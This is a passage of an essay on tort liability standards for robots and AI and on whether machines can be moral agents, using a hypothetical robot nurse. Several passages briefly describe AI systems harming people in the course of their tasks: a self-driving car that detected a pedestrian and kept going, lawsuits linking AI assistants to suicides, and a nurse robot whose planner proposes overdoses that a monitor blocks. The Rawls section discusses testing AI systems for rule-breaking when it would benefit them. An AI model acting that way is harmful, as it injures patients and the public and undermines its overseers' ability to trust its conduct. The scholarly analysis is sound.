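In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) argues that the law discourages automation by imposing more liability for harm caused by machines than for harm caused by people. He imagines a crane operator who misjudges the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passer-by. The operator is liable for carelessness. If the crane instead tips over in normal use, its manufacturer is strictly liable. If a computer operates the crane and makes the same mistake as the human operator, the law treats the accident like the crane tipping over, because a product was defective.

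Abbott would treat the computer as the operator's replacement. If the manufacturer proved that the machine was probably safer on average than a person, the court would ask whether the machine acted carelessly, not whether it was carelessly designed. Otherwise, strict liability would still apply. In one of his examples, Tesla predicts one death per 200 million miles from its self-driving cars, but the plaintiffs show that the real figure is one per 50 million. American drivers at the time averaged roughly one per 85 million, so the cars would be less safe than human drivers and Tesla would be strictly liable.

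A robot can perform well on average and still perform badly at particular tasks. Abbott imagines a self-driving car that has fewer collisions than people do but hits white cars more often. He would apply negligence even when it hits a white car, because it has fewer collisions overall. The manufacturer would still have to pay the white car's owner if a reasonable driver would have avoided the collision.

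Comparing a robot with a human works less well when the robot can do something people can't. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, after dark. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, early enough to stop, but Uber had disabled the automatic braking. A careful human driver might not have seen her in time. If a court judged the car only by what a reasonable human driver could have seen, it could excuse a car that had detected her and kept going.

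Courts could avoid this result by treating better sensors like a surgeon's extra skill. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites proposals, including one by Selbst, to base foreseeability on what the algorithm can predict. It adds that a system's internal risk estimates could supply the figures for Hand's test. So if the robot nurse logged a 6% risk of harm from an injection, a court could use that figure. But a manufacturer could then reduce its liability by building a robot that estimates fewer risks, so the court would also have to ask what the robot should have estimated.

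### Judging people against machines

Once computers are safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would judge people by what a computer would have done. Suppose someone driving at 40 miles per hour hits a child who ran into the road 150 feet ahead. If a self-driving car of the same model would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver would be liable under this standard, even if no human could have stopped in time. Abbott's 2020 book, *The Reasonable Robot*, develops the idea of machines as a legal benchmark further.

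Abbott cites *Vaughan v. Menlove* to defend holding people to the standard of a better machine. The law already holds people of below-average ability to a standard they cannot reach, and better machines would put everyone else in the same position. He accepts that this amounts to strict liability for human drivers, who could still drive but at their own risk. He makes exceptions where no suitable machine was available, where it cost too much, or where there was another strong reason not to use one, such as a rule requiring a human operator.

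A less radical option is to keep the reasonable-person standard and hold that a reasonable person would let the machine drive. Abbott objects to this by imagining a self-driving car that is ten times safer than people overall but half as safe on ice. Under this option, a careful driver who skids on black ice would be liable for having driven at all, although she was safer there than the machine. His own test handles this case better, because the computer would have skidded too.

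Stopping distances make it easy to compare a driver with a computer, but much of nursing has no equivalent measure. A machine might set the standard for checking a dose, but it is harder to say what a computer would have done for a frightened patient.

### Judging the machine's record

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, thinks that comparing AI only with people would set too low a standard, since AI should outperform them at many tasks. Comparing it only with other algorithms is often impossible because there are too few. He therefore proposes a combined benchmark, under which an algorithm is negligent if it causes injury more often than humans and machines do on average when engaged in the same type of conduct. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his formula as a "weighted average of harm".

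Suppose human drivers average 2 crashes per million miles and existing self-driving systems average 1. A new system averages 1.5 but has driven too little to affect the self-driving average.

| Who does most of the driving | Crashes by people | Crashes by machines | Benchmark per million miles | New system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (900 million miles to 100 million) | 1,800 | 100 | 1.9 | Passes |
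| Machines (900 million miles to 100 million) | 200 | 900 | 1.1 | Fails |

The same system that passes while machines are rare fails once they are common. Diamantis considers this an advantage, because the legal standard for AI rises as algorithms improve and spread. He also claims the rule encourages firms to release "all and only" the algorithms that make people safer overall.

That claim is too strong, because the effect on safety depends on whom the new system replaces. At 1.5 crashes per million miles, the system is safer than a human driver but less safe than an existing machine. A benchmark of 1.1 would discourage a firm from releasing it even if it replaced only human drivers, while a benchmark of 1.9 would let the firm replace safer machines with it and pay nothing.

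The rule is also all or nothing. With a benchmark of 1.9 crashes per million miles, a firm whose fleet has 18 crashes in 10 million miles pays for none of them, while a firm whose fleet has 20 pays for all 20. A firm close to the benchmark has a strong reason to improve, but a firm well below it doesn't reduce its liability costs by preventing another crash until the benchmark falls.

Chance can decide whether a new system passes. If the system with a true rate of 1.5 crashes per million miles has driven only 2 million miles, it should have about three crashes, but there is a 35% chance that it will have four or more and appear to fail. Harm from a hospital robot would be rarer and harder to count. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out that no system yet tracks harms from AI, so the reported number is a minimum. Human nurses' mistakes also go unreported, so it is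 hard to know whether complete data would favour the robot or the nurses.

### Can a rate replace judgment of a single act?

In the 2024 Corporate Crime Reporter interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, the interviewer asked whether there would be liability if a self-driving car met the standard but malfunctioned and killed someone. Diamantis said there would be none, as long as the AI causes fewer accidents than the baseline.

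Under negligence law, a driver who runs a red light and causes a crash is liable even if she has driven for thirty years without an accident. Under Diamantis's rule, a company's defence would rest entirely on its system's record. The rule can be unfair to companies too, since a firm whose system is above the baseline would apparently have to pay even for a crash that no careful driver could have avoided.

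The benchmark is also an average, which is different from a reasonable-driver standard. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, a March 2026 commentary, notes that the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The robotaxi company Waymo therefore also compares its cars with an imaginary driver who is always attentive and never tired. The safety researcher Philip Koopman prefers a "careful and competent" driver who adjusts to the context, an idea reflected in the title of Koopman and Widen's *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023). *Mind the Gaps* (2025) similarly discusses liability for systems that perform worse than a human taking due care in the same conditions.

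A robot can be safer than humans on average and still be much more dangerous to a minority. Suppose human nurses seriously harm 2 patients in every 10,000, whatever the patient's condition. A robot harms 1 in 10,000 of most patients, but 10 in 10,000 of the 5% who have sleep apnoea. Its overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 per 10,000, which is lower than the nurses' rate, although patients with sleep apnoea are five times safer with a human. For cars, Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* proposes requiring a tenfold improvement overall and also forbidding performance worse than human driving in any one set of conditions. On a ward, a similar rule would protect patients with sleep apnoea only if somebody counted them separately.

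A rate is good evidence about whether the robot should be on the ward, but it can't show whether the robot took reasonable care of a particular patient, which depends on what happened that night. Abbott's proposal stays closer to the reasonable-person standard because he uses the rate to answer the general question and then examines the robot's act in the particular case.

### Erratic behaviour and the kind of mistake

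Rane wants AI researchers to make reasonable behaviour an explicit goal, but does not offer a formula for liability. Rane also wants them to study the kinds of mistake a system makes as well as the number, including whether a person could understand a mistake, work around it and limit the damage. Suppose two robot nurses have the same error rate of one per 10,000 doses. One sometimes gives a painkiller ten minutes late after a software update, and the other sometimes gives a patient the drugs meant for the person in the next bed. Human nurses can watch the clock after an update, but they can't easily prepare for a random swap, which is also much more dangerous.

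Rane treats reasonableness as a minimum for systems that affect people. It would be a poor target for a program that plays Go or predicts protein shapes, because such programs are useful partly for finding solutions that people would not.

The company behind the second robot might argue that nobody could have foreseen the swap. Rane answers with *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels*, the flaming rat case, in which petrol near a lighted heater made an explosion foreseeable even though the rat's role was not. Fletcher Law Office's *Rat on Fire* recounts that Daniels died in the explosion and his family sued his employer and won at trial. The employer appealed to the Supreme Court of Mississippi and lost. According to Abnormal Use's *The Flaming Rat Case*, Daniels was working in an 8-by-10-foot room.

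Rane's reasoning also applies to a crash on San Francisco's Bay Bridge in November 2022. A Tesla suddenly changed lanes and stopped, and the resulting eight-car pile-up injured nine people. The driver blamed the car's self-driving software. Nobody could have predicted that pile-up, but if the software did cause the stop, the failure was of a familiar kind, because Tesla owners had filed 354 complaints of unexpected braking with the federal regulator over nine months in 2021 and 2022.

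Foreseeability alone does not establish negligence, however. Daniels's employer could have banned petrol near the heater, and someone suing a robot company must also identify a precaution the company could have taken, such as a limit on doses or a human check. If the only possible precaution is not to use the robot, a court applying Hand's test has to count the loss of the robot's benefits as part of the burden of that precaution. If "something will go wrong" is a specific enough description of the risk, every accident is foreseeable and foreseeability no longer limits liability.

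Selbst reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about people who use AI for advice. A doctor may follow a program because it finds patterns she can't, but then she often can't tell its mistakes from its insights. If the program is wrong once in 1,000 cases and each check takes two minutes, she would have to spend about 33 hours checking to reach one error, and might not recognise it. Selbst therefore expects injured people to lose negligence claims regularly, because errors become "statistical certainties embedded within the technology" instead of anyone's fault. He thinks the law may need to require at least that AI be interpretable and transparent.

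Rane and Selbst disagree less than they seem to, because Rane is mostly concerned with manufacturers and Selbst with the people who use the machines. A manufacturer that has seen thousands of test results can foresee erratic behaviour and build in limits. A doctor who knows the error rate still can't tell which recommendation to reject. But Selbst does not want hospitals and professionals to escape their duties by "buying a fancier computer". A hospital that installs a robot and ignores its false alarms has itself been careless.

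Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, disputes the view that robots pose formidable problems for negligence law. His title alludes to *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that doesn't normally happen without negligence. If a robot nurse injected ten times the prescribed dose, the patient's family might not have to find the faulty line of code. The doctrine would help them less if the company could show that even careful engineering leaves a few such errors.

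### Paying for harm that was nobody's fault

Strict liability would avoid these problems of proof, but it needs a justification for making people pay even when they acted reasonably. The usual justifications are economic, for example that businesses can spread the cost. *Just Strict Liability* argues instead that the defendant has wronged someone by giving a machine a task that called for human care.

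The argument is that people avoid hurting one another by noticing who is nearby, using the context to guess what those people will do, and adjusting in time. Negligence law penalises people who do this badly. Someone who sets off dynamite gives up the chance to do it at all, because once the fuse is lit the explosive cannot adjust to a passer-by. On this theory, that is why courts hold even careful blasters strictly liable. It holds that a company that sends out a driverless car should be strictly liable too, because, like the blaster, it has treated the people in the way as unworthy of "authentic human care".

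The paper proposes keeping negligence where AI assists a person who remains in control and applying strict liability where AI replaces the person. A hospital whose nurses use software to check doses would therefore be liable only for carelessness. If it left a robot in sole charge of the ward at night, it would have to pay for any injuries the robot caused, even if there were fewer injuries than before.

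This explains why good statistics might not satisfy a patient's family. They could accept that the robot was safer than the average nurse and still feel that the hospital had left their mother without anyone to care for her. The comparison with dynamite is weaker, because a morally competent robot nurse, unlike dynamite, would notice laboured breathing, understand what it meant for this patient and call for help. *Just Strict Liability* describes the relevant kind of cognition as biologically unique to human beings, but then it has to explain why biology matters when the patient gets the same attention. The theory also seems to cover automatic lifts, which replaced human operators, and few people think that a building's owner wrongs visitors by installing one.

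Abbott and Diamantis object to strict liability mainly because of its effect on innovation and safety. Diamantis argues that it slows innovation and puts domestic firms at a disadvantage abroad. Abbott emphasises the harm from delay, since more than 37,000 people die on United States roads each year and human error is involved in 94% of crashes. Machines make errors too, so they wouldn't necessarily prevent 94% of crashes, but strict liability could still delay a safer machine. Suppose people have 2 crashes per million miles and pay only for the half they cause carelessly, which is 1 crash. If a machine has 1 crash per million miles, damages are also owed for 1 under strict liability, so halving the number of crashes doesn't reduce the bill.

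The disadvantage shrinks as the machine improves. At 0.2 crashes per million miles, its maker would pay for a fifth as many crashes as human drivers do, and would save money with every further crash the machine avoided. Strict liability therefore mainly discourages machines that are only slightly safer than people. Their advantage is also the hardest to prove, which is a reason to be cautious about relaxing the rule. Abbott accepts that liability alone will not determine whether automation happens, because consumer demand and lower costs will drive it anyway.

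### Who pays

Suppose a model of robot nurse has a better safety record than human nurses, but one robot of that model injects ten times the prescribed dose and the patient dies.

| Approach | What the court examines | Who compensates the family |
|---|---|---|
| Existing American product liability | Whether the robot was defective | The manufacturer or seller, if it was |
| Negligence by the user, as in Selbst | Whether the hospital used the robot carefully | The hospital, if it did not |
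| Abbott | Whether a competent nurse would have given the dose | The manufacturer and others in the supply chain |
| Diamantis | Whether the model injures people more often than the combined benchmark | Nobody, because the model beats the benchmark |
| *Just Strict Liability* | Whether the robot replaced a human carer | The hospital, probably, whatever the robot's record |

None of these rules makes the robot pay. Abbott points out that computers own nothing and would not respond to the threat of liability as a person might. He considers making owners pay but prefers to hold manufacturers liable, because they can do the most to improve safety and because the owners may be the victims.

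Diamantis's result is the hardest to accept, because the family would get nothing for an error that would probably have cost a human nurse's employer a large sum. Manufacturers could pay into a fund that compensates such families without treating the company as careless. The United States has a similar arrangement for vaccine injuries, and according to research Abbott cites, it encouraged vaccine development by protecting manufacturers from liability.

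### What courts and legislatures have decided

Abbott and Diamantis both propose changes to the law, but courts have to fit robots into existing categories. Fathom explains that negligence generally governs services, while a stricter standard often applies to mass-produced goods. It adds that many courts have recently used negligence for claims about apps and algorithms. A robot nurse is a mass-produced object that provides a service through software, so lawyers could argue for either standard. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) favour several approaches over a single rule for all AI, and ask whether tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, can make them work together.

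Court cases have so far done little to establish which standard applies. Uber quickly settled privately with Herzberg's relatives, which left no ruling for other courts to follow. AI Standard of Care's *Autonomous Vehicle AI Liability* reports a $329 million jury verdict in a case against Tesla in August 2025, but such a verdict does not bind other courts either. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* mentions dozens of lawsuits that link psychotic breakdowns and suicides to AI assistants. None of these cases involves a robot that cares for patients.

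Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed how American courts treat technical standards. Complying with a standard almost never settles a case, and failing to comply is rarely enough to lose one. Courts treat the standard as evidence and decide for themselves what was reasonable. Hurwitz and Lu expect the same for AI, so a manufacturer could show the jury its robot's benchmark scores but could not rely on them to end the case. Diamantis's rule would make a statistic decisive, which probably requires a statute. He expected American states to enact one, since they already collect much of the data.

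Legislatures can also replace part of the standard with a rule. Lawfare gives the example of traffic laws, where breaking one can itself prove that someone acted unreasonably. A statute could similarly require a robot to get a second check before every morphine injection.

Britain has gone further for cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, such cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers to be authorised. So Britain uses a version of the reasonable driver to decide which cars may drive themselves, but doesn't make victims prove that the car drove badly. The European Union's product liability directive of 2024 covers software as well as physical goods, and gave member states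 until December 2026 to write it into national law. It could help a patient injured by a defective robot nurse in France or Germany. Neither British Act covers hospital robots, so a patient in Britain would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability.

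## Whether moral competence requires moral agency

A court could apply any of these rules to a robot nurse without deciding whether the robot is a moral agent. Malle and Scheutz also separate moral competence from moral agency, but some philosophers doubt that this is possible. These philosophers think a machine that is not a moral agent might call a second doctor at the right moment, but could not do so for the reason that the patient's pain matters.

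The question is therefore whether something can reliably do what a reasonable person would do, in response to the right considerations, without being a moral agent. The answer depends partly on what "moral agent" means. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) lists several meanings, including having moral obligations, acting competently in moral matters, deserving praise or blame, and being answerable to others. If acting competently were enough, every morally competent robot would be a moral agent by definition. Semler uses a more demanding definition, on which a moral agent can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does.

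The phrase "for the right considerations" is also ambiguous. In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, Ho distinguishes normative reasons, facts that count for or against an act, from motivating reasons, which move someone to act. If a robot could save a drowning girl and doesn't, it has failed to do what the normative reasons required, even if it cannot think about reasons at all. Negligence law is mostly concerned with normative reasons. A patient's laboured breathing is a reason to call for help, whatever the nurse thinks or feels. The philosophical dispute is about whether a machine can have motivating reasons.

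The philosopher James Moor distinguishes machines that merely have ethics designed into them, like a clothes iron that switches itself off, from "explicit ethical agents", which can identify ethical problems and work out what to do about them. His "full ethical agents" can do this and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Malle and Scheutz hope to build an explicit agent without having to show that it is a full one. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that the two categories are the same.

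### Free choice and knowing right from wrong

What philosophers call the standard account of moral agency makes it hard for a machine to qualify. Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, gives a version that makes consciousness a condition:

1. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to tell right from wrong.
2. Both abilities presuppose consciousness.
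3. So nothing without consciousness can be a moral agent.

Himma divides telling right from wrong into four abilities. An agent has to understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic principles such as the ban on harming people without cause, notice which facts make a principle relevant, and apply it correctly in clear cases. For example, it must recognize that these principles forbid firing a loaded gun at someone's head.

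None of the four obviously requires consciousness. Himma argues that praise, censure and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. That may well be true, but it concerns how to respond to an agent after it has acted. A robot nurse could notice a change in a patient's breathing, connect it with the duty to call for help and make the call, even if it could not feel ashamed of failing.

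Himma's case is stronger for free choice. *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (Coeckelbergh, 2009) summarizes his view as being that free choice requires conscious deliberation. But a machine can compare options and pick one, so Himma needs a further argument that this is a free choice only if the machine consciously experiences making the comparison.

Being programmed does not by itself show that a robot cannot choose freely. Himma's example of an unfree act is someone who has received an injection that makes him uncontrollably angry. The drug overrides the man's judgment, whereas a robot uses its program to make judgments, much as a nurse uses her upbringing and training. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, points out that circumstances, past actions and abilities limit everyone's freedom, and that a machine might likewise be free within the limits of its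 design. These arguments do not prove that a robot can choose freely.

In 2006, Deborah Johnson, who works on the ethics of computing, reached a conclusion similar to Himma's. She argued that an action has to come from the agent's own intention to act, and that computers have no such intentions, only purposes people have built into them. Her contrast fits the iron very well, but it fits less well when a robot forms a plan no designer foresaw, such as asking a visiting surgeon for help because the phones are down. Johnson could reply that the plan still serves a goal somebody else chose.

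Other writers tie full moral agency to biology. Torrance, in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, examines the "Organic view", which holds that computer-controlled humanoids can't be full moral agents because they lack certain properties of living things. None of these accounts rules out a robot behaving as a careful nurse would.

### Agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a much lower threshold in 2004. They avoid questions about consciousness by defining agency in terms of what an observer can record:

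1. Anything that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, at a chosen level of description, is an agent.
2. An agent that can cause moral good or harm is a moral agent.
3. Some machines meet these conditions.
4. So a machine can be a moral agent without having a mind.

A robot nurse is interactive if it and the ward affect each other. It is autonomous if it can change its state without anyone prompting it, for example by starting a round of the beds. It is adaptable if experience changes the rules it acts on, for example when it learns which patients sleep badly.

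Whether the robot counts as adaptable depends on the level of description. A visitor who watches it for one night may see a fixed routine, while a ward manager who watches for a month sees it learn. An engineer who reads the code may find only a learning procedure that never changes. The robot is therefore adaptable only in the manager's description, and Floridi and Sanders would choose among the three according to what the description is for.

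The step from causing harm to being a moral agent is the hardest to accept. Suppose a hospital mattress senses how a patient is lying, moves air between its cells during the night and gradually learns what suits her. It is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and it can cause or prevent bedsores, yet few people would call it a moral agent. The mattress is a better counterexample than Véliz's tornado, which also acts without human help but is not adaptable, because it does not learn.

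Floridi and Sanders could accept this result, since they mean only that the mattress is a source of morally significant effects. But their definition can't distinguish the mattress from a robot that calls a doctor because a patient is in pain, and the dispute is about that difference.

DeBaets argues that a moral agent needs a body of some kind, the ability to learn, empathy, and an aim directed at the good, but does not need consciousness. Empathy here means recognising that others have needs and beliefs of their own. A robot might recognise these partly by measuring tone of voice and signs of stress. It must at least be able to tell a person from an object, such as a toddler from a magazine rack, before it tries to help.

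Aiming at the good is the most useful of these conditions because it excludes accidental good results. A robot that rings the doctor every hour on a timer will sometimes do so when a patient needs help, but it isn't pursuing her good. Requiring a body is less convincing. DeBaets wants moral agents to have real effects in the physical world, and allows the body to be remote or distributed. But a program that only advises a nurse about doses can also affect whether a patient lives.

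### Going by appearances

Coeckelbergh objects that the standard account makes moral agency depend on mental states, which people cannot directly observe in one another. Even a court trying someone for murder has to go by what the person did and how they appear. Since people already treat one another as moral agents on this basis, he concludes that they are justified in treating a robot the same way to the extent that it appears similar to them. He calls the agency they ascribe to it "virtual" moral agency.

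Coeckelbergh's view describes everyday practice well, and it fits the students who accused Robovie of lying after it scored their game wrongly. Its weakness is that it assumes appearances are equally good evidence for people and for robots. When a colleague winces, we have good reason to think she is in pain, because she has a body like ours and nobody designed her to wince. But a manufacturer can give a robot any expression. Coeckelbergh accepts that some ways of judging by appearances are better than others, but it is hard to say what makes them better without some idea of what produces the appearances.

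Suppose a hospital buys two robot nurses with identical software, and only one has a face. People may well attribute more agency to that one. But both robots will detect the same changes in breathing and call the same doctors, so the face doesn't affect whether either takes reasonable care.

Behdadi and Munthe would rather ask how far to include machines in practices that normally assume the participants are moral agents than debate what machines really are. They think that debate is deadlocked between the standard conception of agency and functionalist conceptions, which define agency by what a system does, and that it has little practical use. Their question is a sensible one for a hospital, although the answer will still depend on what the machine can do.

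### Must a reason matter to whoever acts on it?

Véliz makes the most direct case against the possibility of acting for the right considerations without being a moral agent. She borrows the philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and acts exactly like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, protect the vulnerable and sometimes betray its friends, and it would feel neither joy nor guilt. Véliz thinks that algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of the tasks they perform, and that neither can be moral agents:

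1. A moral agent has to respond to moral reasons.
2. A consideration is a reason for someone only if it matters to them.
3. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel.
4. Algorithms cannot feel.
5. So algorithms cannot respond to moral reasons and are not moral agents.

In one of Véliz's examples, a robot sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. She says the person's struggle is an instruction for the robot rather than a reason, because the robot has no desire to help and no idea how aching arms feel. She adds that you can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons.

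That last point was more convincing in 2021 than it is now. A robot running on a language model may well revise its plan if someone tells it that the patient has sleep apnoea, without anyone changing its program. Véliz can reply that this is only a more flexible way of following instructions, but her argument then depends on the claim that nothing matters to a being that cannot feel.

If "matters" means "is felt to matter", the claim is true by definition, but it is unclear why acting for a reason requires anything to matter in that sense. If it means "influences what the agent does in the right way", a machine might qualify. Ordinary cases suggest that feeling is not always needed. At the end of a long shift, a nurse may feel nothing about her patient and still check the dose because a mistake could kill him. It seems natural to say that his safety is her reason. Véliz can answer that the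 nurse understands the danger because she has felt pain and concern at other times, so the case doesn't refute her. The dispute is then about what someone must have felt in the past, rather than what she feels when she acts.

The zombie is also a problem for Véliz's claim that without sentience, no agent can identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them, because a zombie nurse would by definition respond exactly as a sentient nurse does. If "respond adequately" means more than behaving well, a robot might still meet the reasonable-person standard. Otherwise, the claim is a prediction about real machines, and the evidence for it is mixed. Kilov and colleagues found that people rated language models' moral reasoning at or above human level when the morally important features of a case were clear, but below it when those features were unclear.

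### Rules, judgment and the right motive

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines cannot make moral judgments. As Semler reports it, the argument runs like this:

1. No list of rules can capture morality completely.
2. A machine can only do what its programmers can put into rules.
3. So a machine cannot reproduce moral judgment.

The first claim is plausible and resembles the reason negligence law relies on a standard. The second is weaker. Semler replies that it describes one way of programming machines, and that a non-conscious agent could deliberate without a moral rulebook. For example, a language model's computations follow exact instructions, but those instructions need not be moral rules. Nobody wrote an instruction about birthday candles near oxygen, and there may be no short moral rule that matches what the model does with such cases.

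Purves, Jenkins and Strawser were also concerned with acting for the right reasons. Suppose two nurses each refuse a patient more morphine and ring a second doctor. One is worried about his breathing, while the other dislikes him, hopes he will suffer longer, and calls only because someone is watching. A court would find both took reasonable care, but most people would think much worse of the second nurse.

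If a robot that refused the dose had no motives, it would lack the spiteful nurse's malice, which is reassuring, but it would also lack the first nurse's concern. The spiteful nurse is also unreliable, because she may not ring when nobody is watching. A robot could avoid that fault if its behaviour depended on the patient's condition whether or not anyone was watching. So people want both reliability and goodwill from a good motive, and a machine might provide only the reliability.

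### The case for moral agency without consciousness

Semler accepts demanding conditions for moral agency and argues that a machine could meet them anyway. She is concerned with phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like to be in a state, such as the way a burn hurts. She contrasts this with access consciousness, which only requires that information be available for memory and reasoning, and which she agrees that a moral agent needs. Her argument is:

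1. The key capacities for moral agency are action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.
2. Something without phenomenal consciousness could have all of them.
3. So moral agency does not require phenomenal consciousness.

Semler's account of action relies on beliefs, desires and intentions that involve no particular feeling. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport because of that belief, without the belief feeling like anything. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard need not feel like anything either.

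Moral concepts are harder, because many of them concern experience. Semler distinguishes knowing how pain feels from knowing about pain in others. A non-conscious agent could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and that pain changes how people behave. She compares such an agent to a blind person, who can have the concept of red and learn how it affects people's moods without ever having seen it.

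On her account, an agent is responsive to moral reasons if it notices that a fact is morally relevant, treats it as counting for or against an act, and would decide differently if the facts were different. In her example, a man can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower route that would hurt nobody. To be responsive, he has to notice the bystander, count the injury against the quick route, and be able to change his route because of it.

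This part of the argument fits the robot nurse well, and engineers can test much of it by changing one fact about a patient at a time. They can also check whether the robot treats sleep apnoea as a reason for caution or just reacts to the words anywhere in the chart, even in a note that the doctor has ruled it out.

Semler describes moral understanding using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, give one in her own words, draw the right conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. Someone who only follows a rulebook may act correctly without being able to do any of this. None of these abilities seems to require feeling.

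The claim about understanding is also the easiest to doubt. Semler points out that people can see why it matters that someone is a refugee without having been one, and why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what an octopus feels. But these people have all had feelings of their own, and Véliz argues that they need only enough experience to know what pleasure and pain are, not experience of every kind of pain. Semler admits that no existing being understands morality without any consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She thinks her opponents have to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why an experience as minor as stubbing a toe would provide what is missing.

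The challenge is fair, but it does not settle the matter in Semler's favour. Someone who has never felt pain might know every fact about it and still misjudge how much it matters relative to other things. If the robot nurse had this problem, it would make poor decisions, such as letting a patient wait an hour to avoid waking a doctor. Engineers could look for such errors and use patients' reports to correct them. If none remained, Véliz could still say that the robot lacked understanding, but the lack would no longer affect how well it cared for patients.

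Some people cite psychopaths as evidence that moral agency requires feeling. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola notes that psychopaths are good at representing what others feel (cognitive empathy) but do not share the feeling (affective empathy), and concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or may have other problems, such as poor rational self-control. Still, the example shows that someone can know what others feel and not treat them well. A robot would need something else to motivate it, and Semler suggests a desire that others be well off, which on her account need not involve feeling. In a robot, this desire might compete with fewer selfish desires than it would in a person.

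She does not claim that any present system is a moral agent, and expects that the capacities will be hard to build.

### Rawls's reasonable person

The American political philosopher John Rawls also made much of being reasonable, in a different sense from the law's. In *Political Liberalism* he counts someone as a full member of society if they have two "moral powers": a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form and pursue an idea of their own good. He wanted an account of persons that citizens could accept whatever they believed about God, the soul or the mind. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that this account could include machines:

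1. Anything with both moral powers is a person in Rawls's political sense.
2. Neither power requires sentience.
3. So an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person.

The sense of justice is the moral power in Rawls's account that bears on moral competence. It is the ability to understand and apply principles of justice, and to act from them and not merely in accordance with them. An examiner can test whether someone understands and applies the principles, but it is harder to establish that they act from them. Rawls wanted to exclude citizens who keep to fair terms only while it suits them and are ready to cheat when they gain the upper hand.

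Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that Rawls worried about such citizens because they were unreliable, not because they lacked warm feeling. On this reading, an AI system acts from a principle if its commitment holds across a wide range of circumstances, including those in which breaking the principle would benefit it. They suggest testing a system in simulated votes, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, to see whether it stays fair in both. They add that it would be unfair to demand proof of pure motives from a machine, since people cannot prove the purity of their own, as Kant observed.

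Equating a commitment with a reliable disposition is the weakest step. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar include a monitor that intercepts rule-breaking actions among the mechanisms that might make a system reliable. Suppose a robot nurse's planner proposes an overdose every night and the monitor blocks it every time. The robot never gives an overdose, however convenient it would be, but it would be odd to say that it acts from concern for its patients. The principle has to help explain why the robot forms the plan it does. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recognise that this matters when they suggest looking inside a model to find out whether its principles motivate its actions. That would be a better criterion than reliability alone, though harder to apply.

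They do not think current AI systems have either power, or that later systems will acquire these powers unless someone designs them to. A robot nurse might never need to be a person in this sense. It could treat everyone fairly without having an idea of its own good to pursue, and it would then have at most one of the two powers.

A robot with a perfect sense of justice might still fail the law's reasonable-person standard, because that standard applies to conduct, usually on one occasion. Rawls uses "reasonable" to describe people and their attitude to one another. For him, reasonable people are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them, and they accept that others can disagree with them in good faith about religion and morality.

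A person can be reasonable in Rawls's sense and negligent in law, or the reverse. Menlove might have believed that neighbours should treat one another fairly, and supported just laws, and still misjudged the danger of his haystack. A driver who despises most of his fellow citizens can be unreasonable in Rawls's sense and still drive carefully to keep his insurance cheap. The powers Rawls describes determine who can take part in society as an equal, so lacking them changes a person's standing, whereas Menlove's lack of ability would not have lowered the legal standard he had to meet.

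Ripstein, however, argues that reasonable care means care on terms that free and equal people could accept, which brings the legal idea closer to Rawls's. A robot that could understand why Vaughan was entitled to object to the haystack would have part of what both ideas require, but it would also need to know that damp hay can catch fire.

### The same act by a robot and a person

The arguments so far mostly assume that if a robot does exactly what a good person would do, it has done the right thing. Ho denies this. For the sake of argument, Ho accepts a behaviourist idea of moral agency, on which a robot counts as a moral agent if its actions have moral effects and conform to moral norms. The robots in question have no emotions and are not persons. The target is what Ho calls the equivalence thesis, the claim that humans and robots in the same circumstances have the same moral reasons:

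1. People stand by default in relationships with one another in which they expect goodwill, and respond with attitudes such as gratitude and resentment.
2. These relationships give a person an additional reason to help others, sometimes even against their wishes.
3. Robots without emotions do not take part in such relationships by default.
4. So a person can have a reason for an act that a robot in the same position lacks.

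Ho takes the account of these attitudes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. Families offer a familiar example of how reasons depend on who is acting. If a father and a stranger can both save the father's drowning daughter, both should, but the father has the stronger reason. Ho extends this idea to people in general and calls the result a "human-relative reason".

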